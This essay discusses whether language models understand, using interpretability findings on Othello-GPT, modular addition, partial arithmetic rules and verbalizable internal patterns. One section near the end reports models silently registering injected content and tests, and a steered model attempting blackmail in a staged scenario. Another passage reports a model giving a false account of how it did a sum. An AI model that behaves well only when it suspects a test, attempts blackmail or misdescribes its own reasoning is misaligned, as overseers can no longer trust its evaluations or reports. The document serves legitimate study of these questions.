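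The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also includes tracking facts that change. The best evidence for this comes from a model trained on a board game. At the third tier, principled understanding, a model has a rule that connects many facts. The main example is the adding network, in which a single method replaced thousands of separate answers.

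This last claim is the easiest to doubt. The network can't add modulo 114, explain a sum or find somebody else's mistake. A teacher would probably say that a pupil who could do only what this network does had learnt a trick. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by calling such understanding "crystallised", because training has fixed it. They contrast it with "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle when a new problem requires one, and report that language models have had difficulty with puzzles that test for it. That limitation looks less general now that GPT-6 Astra has done well at games whose rules it had to discover. But its success doesn't broaden the adding network's grasp of addition.

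### Information that a model contains but does not use

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on 64 squares, and a single move can turn over several of the opponent's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written lists of moves. It was never given the rules or shown a board, but it learnt to produce legal moves. When the researchers left out of its training all games that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, it could still produce legal moves in those games.

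To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information off a network's internal activity. The simplest kind calculates

**w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is the list of activity levels at one stage of the network, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A positive result means that the feature is present. Simple probes did badly at telling which squares held black discs and which held white ones, but more complicated probes made errors as low as 1.7%. Nanda and other colleagues then found that simple probes read the whole board almost perfectly if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

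Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The moves determine the position, so any record of the moves contains enough information to work out the board, and a complicated probe might be working it out itself. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with a climate model. An expert could find jet streams in its calculations although nothing in it stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. The success of simple probes makes it less likely that the probe worked out the board, but the rest of the model might still not use the information. If nothing uses it, it isn't a representation of the board in the sense that matters here.

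Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it. Researchers can test for this by changing only the suspected representation and seeing whether the output changes to fit. In Othello-GPT, they altered the activity that stood for a disc, as if the disc had changed colour, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than any probe provides, because changing a mere record would not have affected the moves.

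A model may also use a representation for some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found that a pattern linked to the word "Spanish" was active. They replaced it with the pattern for "French". The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern was about as common during this task as during the others, so a probe would not have shown that the model wasn't relying on it.

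Negative results also need careful interpretation, because if an intervention leaves an answer unchanged, the model may have used a second copy of the information that the researchers didn't change. The model needed some information about the language to continue in Spanish, so it must have had that information in another form.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models seem to add ordinary numbers less neatly than the small network adds on its circles. Beckmann and Queloz draw on several studies, including a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that models combine many partial rules. One rule may establish that the sum is even, another its last digit, and another the range it falls in. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that put the sum at roughly 92, another that gave its last digit as 5, and a third that gave its last two digits as 95. The first two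 would have been enough here, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Anthropic's researchers, who traced this computation in 2025, also asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers had found the model using a different method.

The model may still understand the sum, even though it didn't use the method it describes. Wittgenstein distinguished a person's reason from the cause of what he does, and the method with the carried 1 is a good reason for saying that the answer is 95. A pupil who gave it would have shown that he could justify his answer, even if the number had just come to him. The model's explanation is wrong only as an account of how it got the answer, but that makes it a poor guide to where the model will fail. Someone who believed it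 would expect mistakes in carrying, whereas partial rules might instead produce a number that has the right last digit but is in the wrong range.

Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Even Othello-GPT combines its record of the board with shortcuts, including units that track how far the game has gone and favour moves common in its later stages. It also seems to rely less on that record towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then.

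A language model can contain a correct procedure for logic and still make logical mistakes. *All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions* is a strange argument, but its conclusion follows from its premises. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that handles the form of such arguments correctly. The models were still less likely to accept this argument than one with sensible premises about fruit, because other mechanisms that respond to the content overrode the correct one.

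Researchers can partly separate these mechanisms even in larger models. Merullo and colleagues removed connections that matter for only a few inputs and kept those that matter for many. The model became worse at reciting memorised text and at answering factual questions without a source to read, but most of its logical reasoning remained intact. This resembles the adding network, except that training removed that network's stored answers, while large models keep theirs alongside more general methods.

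People use shortcuts too, so a mixture of mechanisms doesn't by itself rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think people deserve more trust than language models because people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. But many people who add 36 and 59 correctly have never looked for a principle behind carrying, and their friends still say they understand addition. The comparison therefore works better for science than for everyday arithmetic.

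### The same outputs from different insides

Two networks can also give the same answers in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks that learn modular addition under different training settings can end up with different circuits, which are groups of connected parts that each perform one computation. One simple design used about half as many frequencies as there are hours on the clock, which would be 56 for a 113-hour clock, while networks of the type that Nanda and colleagues studied used far fewer. The paper also proposes that a single algorithm, described abstractly enough, underlies the different circuits. Whether two networks add in the same way may therefore depend on how detailed the description is.

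The difference is easier to see in networks that Akarsh Kumar and colleagues described in 2025. Each network draws one picture, such as a skull, by taking a position in the picture and giving the colour there. Some came from a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others by the usual method to draw the same pictures. Changing a single connection in a bred network could open the skull's mouth and leave the rest of the face much as it was, while such changes in a trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that matched no part of a face.

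Nobody could tell the two kinds of network apart by looking at the skulls they draw. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to change the picture, because only one is organised around parts such as the mouth. It might also affect how easily each could learn to draw something new. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same kind of disorganisation, but a network that draws a single skull is weak evidence about one trained on a large part of the internet.

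### What a model is ready to put into words

The pattern for "Spanish" came from a method that Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens. They measured how small changes in a model's activity at one stage affect which words it is likely to produce then or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them one pattern of activity for each word the model can produce. When that pattern is present, the model is more likely to use the word at some point. They could then look for these patterns while the model was reading or writing something else.

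In one test, the researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered 8. Neither the question nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the pattern for "spider" appeared while the model worked out the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Across fifty questions that needed an unstated step of this kind, similar replacements produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with two larger models.

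Replacing "spider" with "ant" took effect at an earlier stage than replacing 8 with 6, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has. If the pattern for "ant" had worked only because it already contained some of the pattern for "6", both replacements should have taken effect at the same stage. The failures are harder to interpret, because the patterns may not match the model's own representations exactly, or the model may sometimes reach the answer in another way.

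These patterns make up only a small part of a model's activity, and in the researchers' measurements they never accounted for more than a tenth of its variation. When the strongest of them were blocked, the model could still write fluently, classify texts and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero when the block covered enough stages of the model. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

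The study also tested whether the model's reports about itself depend on the same patterns. The researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer", and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it said it had been thinking of rugby. Its report therefore depended on an internal state, not just on what people usually say when asked such a question. The account of carrying the 1 shows that this isn't true of every report. A model may be able to report what it is working with without being able to report how it works. Similarly, Ruth can say that the man on the platform is Daniel but not how her visual system picked him out.

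Anthropic studied its own models here, so outside scrutiny is important. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged questions with one of the researchers while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. The report compares the patterns to a theory of conscious access in the brain, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. It makes a claim about what the patterns do and takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

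### When a model registers that it is being tested

The same methods have shown that a model can register something important about its situation without mentioning it. During a safety check, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results. As it read them, patterns for words such as "fake" and "injection" (instructions or claims slipped into a model's input to mislead it) became active. Its reply ignored the results and did not mention this suspicion. Someone who saw only the reply would not have known whether the model had judged the results false or overlooked them.

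Models can similarly register that a situation is a test. Gurnee and colleagues describe a staged situation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. In 71% of runs, the model later said in its reasoning that the situation was a test, so the recognition was often unstated only at first. PH, by contrast, remained unable to say whose faces had affected him.

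The unaltered model behaved well in all 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns linked to testing, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on taking the situation to be a test. However, removing nearly thirty patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, and it still refused in the large majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds. Similarly, if the railway company's model answers carefully because the questions look like an exam, its score is a less reliable guide to how it treats real passengers, even if every question was new.

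Whether this counts as recognising a test depends on what recognition requires. Ruth had met Daniel before, but the model had not encountered this particular test, so it did not recognise the test in that sense. Its case is closer to Russell's example of someone who recognises a cat by knowing that it is a cat. The internal evidence supports that description because the pattern affects what the model does next in ways that fit a test. But the researchers could label the pattern "fictional" only by finding which word it made the model more likely to produce.

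### Is the mechanism the understanding?

If researchers could explain the railway's model as completely as they explained the adding network, they would have direct evidence of whether the model understands, assuming understanding is an inner state. Their explanation would also meet Wittgenstein's demand for a way to find out how a mental apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Researchers now have such a way for the adding network, since their description of its circles includes much more than the fact that it can add.

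But researchers have to decide which inner state to look for. Beckmann and Queloz look for mechanisms that make connections because they already hold that understanding consists in grasping connections. Someone who thought understanding requires a stake in what the words are about, or a place among people who hold one another to account, could accept every measurement and still deny that the model understands. The measurements are direct evidence of a mechanism, but treating them as evidence of understanding requires an account of what understanding is.

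The adding network also raises a problem about timing. After 9,000 passes it already contained much of the circle method, but it still did badly on questions it hadn't seen. If having the method is understanding, the network understood addition before it could add. A defender of this view could say that the understanding was there but blocked, as some researchers think PH's recognition was. They would then have to say how much of the method must be in place, and the loss curves don't show a point where understanding begins. They could instead require the method to control the network's answers, but then understanding includes being able to give the right answers, and the inner state alone is not enough.

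A Wittgensteinian can explain this example more easily. On his view, the circles cause the network to answer correctly, but the network could add only once its answers were reliably correct. He can also accept that the findings help predict answers nobody has tested. For example, researchers who know that a model uses the circle method can expect it to be right about a pair of numbers it has never seen, and if they find that content overrides logic in a model's reasoning, they can expect mistakes with odd premises. Likewise, the mixture of rules behind 36 + 59 matters to him mainly because it may fail on other sums.

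However, he has a harder time explaining why mechanisms should matter when there is nothing left to predict. A look-up machine for ordinary conversation would need an impossibly large table, but one for addition modulo 113 needs only 12,769 entries. It would give the same answer as the adding network to every question either can receive. If mechanisms matter only for predicting answers, he has no reason to prefer one to the other, though most people would want to say that the network adds and the machine just looks up answers.

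He can reply that neither understands addition, because neither can explain a sum or apply it to a clock with a different number of hours. That seems right about these two, but the reply wouldn't work for a table that also contained every explanation anybody could ask for. If he denies that such a table understands, he has to admit that how a machine produces its answers can matter even when it would never change them. Wittgenstein's remarks on the pianola are compatible with this, since in them Wittgenstein treats a machine's wiring as determining when it began to read.

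A mechanism can disqualify a system's answers as signs of understanding, but it doesn't follow that understanding is some other mechanism. Similarly, a chess player who gets every move from a hidden earpiece hasn't played well, but not having an earpiece isn't what makes someone play well. Finding a mixture of partial rules in the railway's model wouldn't disqualify its answers, but the company should then test the model on tickets for which the rules give different answers.
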